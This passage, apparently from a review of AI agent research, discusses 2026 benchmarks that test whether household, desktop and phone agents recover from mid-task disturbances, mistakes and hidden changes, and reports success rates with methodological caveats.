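Explicit recovery is better evidence of goal pursuit, but of a different goal, which is to reproduce the state shown in the screenshot. An agent that succeeds has steered toward that state from a starting point it did not choose.

Bang and colleagues could have tested whether the agents still pursued the original goal by letting them continue from the same disturbed states to the end and applying the benchmark's own check. They would also have needed to replay the remaining actions directly from each disturbed state to find the cases where the disturbance made no difference.

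### Disturbing an agent and scoring the finished task

The best test of this kind from 2026 uses simulated households rather than desktops. In *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models that take in images and text chose a robot's actions, such as opening a cupboard or picking up a cup. The same program carried out the actions for every model, so differences in motor control could not affect the results. The models received images but no message about whether an action had worked.

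In 180 of the tasks, something went wrong partway through. The robot might lose its grip on an object or go to the wrong place, or a clean dish might become dirty again. Each of these tasks had a matching task with the same scene and starting state but no such event. The researchers scored the final state of the household, so any route to the goal counted, and they allowed extra actions to fix the problem.

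The table shows success rates for six of the ten models, averaged over three runs. The last column includes only the runs in which the event occurred.

| Model | Event switched off | Event switched on | Runs in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 59.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 52.8% | 42.2% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 43.9% | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41.9% | 32.4% | 45.1% |
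| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 19.1% | 12.0% | 19.4% |
| Molmo2-ER-4B | 11.7% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because it includes only runs that got far enough for the event to occur, which excludes many that had already failed. If we assume that the excluded runs would have failed with or without the event, GPT-6 Astra reached the event in about 84% of runs (59.6/70.8). In the twin tasks, it would have succeeded in about 86% of the runs that got that far (72.8/84.2). On that assumption, the event lowered its success rate from about 86% to 71%, so the model usually recovered.

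Replaying a fixed list of actions is a poor explanation for these recoveries, because it would leave a dropped cup where it fell and a dirty dish dirty. But a model that tends to repeat actions could recover from a slipped grip by luck. This is a real possibility, because about a third of failed runs on the full benchmark included the same action at least three times in a row. Repetition is a less likely explanation when an object has moved.

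The models also needed to see what was happening. When Wei and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Astra's images with black ones, its success rate across all 870 tasks in the benchmark fell from 42.1% to 6.1%. Telling the models whether their last action had worked raised their success rates by 7 to 12 percentage points. Many of their failures may therefore come from not noticing a problem rather than from abandoning the goal.

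### Taking over after a mistake

Researchers have also measured how often computer and phone agents complete tasks after a mistake, usually by starting them from mistakes in recorded runs. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had desktop agents take over immediately after a mistake or up to five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. OpenCUA-32B finished 45.5% and 25.9%. These rates are far above the scores for implicit recovery in ReTRACE, but the models and cases differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the scoring rule. The main results also don't include a comparison without the mistake.

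*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by starting phone agents just before and just after the first mistake in a recorded run. For an agent that takes over from another, the mistake is much like a disturbance imposed by an experimenter. In the larger set of 312 cases, the mistake lowered GUI-Owl-7B's success rate from 40.4% to 27.2%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 62.2% to 58.3%. Gemini Flash 3.8 did slightly better after the mistake (61.5% against 58.3%), a difference small enough to be chance. A single mistake was therefore often easy for the stronger agents to overcome.

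Lim and colleagues also tested two remedies. Returning the agent to the state before the mistake raised success by 8.8 points for mistakes in the first three steps, but by only 3.4 points for those after seven or more. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying one good action didn't help with early mistakes but raised success by 5.9 points for late ones. They measured this second benefit against supplying a bad action, so the two remedies aren't directly comparable. Still, agents could sometimes finish the task without going back.

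Sometimes an agent has to go back and repair something. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) restarted agents partway through their own failed runs on long desktop tasks. GPT 5.5 completed the task from 21.7% of these states, Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7% and EvoCUA-32B from 4.6%. These rates don't measure recovery in general, because each agent restarted only from runs it had already failed.

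When a mistake in one application had affected work in another, agents completed the task only if they returned to the first application. Without hints, they returned there in only 33% of runs, and usually corrected just the later output. When Hu and colleagues told them where the mistake was, they returned in 93% of runs, but only about a tenth of those runs succeeded. The agents therefore had trouble both finding the mistake and repairing it.

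### Changes the agent has to discover

An agent can also fail to recover because it never learned of the disturbance. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, changed a record after the agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment, and the location of a session changed during the task. It booked correctly in none of 16 runs when nothing drew its attention to the change, in 2 of 16 when a message reminded it to check the original record, and in 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the new location.

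The agent could make the right booking, but it rarely looked at the record again. In a second task, it had to approve an insurance claim after the payment limit changed. It checked the policy again without a reminder and approved the correct amount in all ten runs. So the same model can correct for a hidden change in one task and miss it in another. The samples are small, but the clinic failures are poor evidence that the agent lacked the goal, because it succeeded in nearly every run once it was shown the new location.

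Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, made lasting changes to tasks before the agent started, such as making a folder read-only. They kept a changed task only if the original solution now failed and an adapted one worked. This is a useful form of replay control because it excludes tasks that an agent could still solve by replaying the original solution. On one set of 140 tasks that agents perform by typing commands, GPT-5.5's success fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, so it adapted in most cases where replay would have failed. The changes were in place from the start, so the experiment tests whether an agent can revise its approach, not whether it recovers from a disturbance mid-run.
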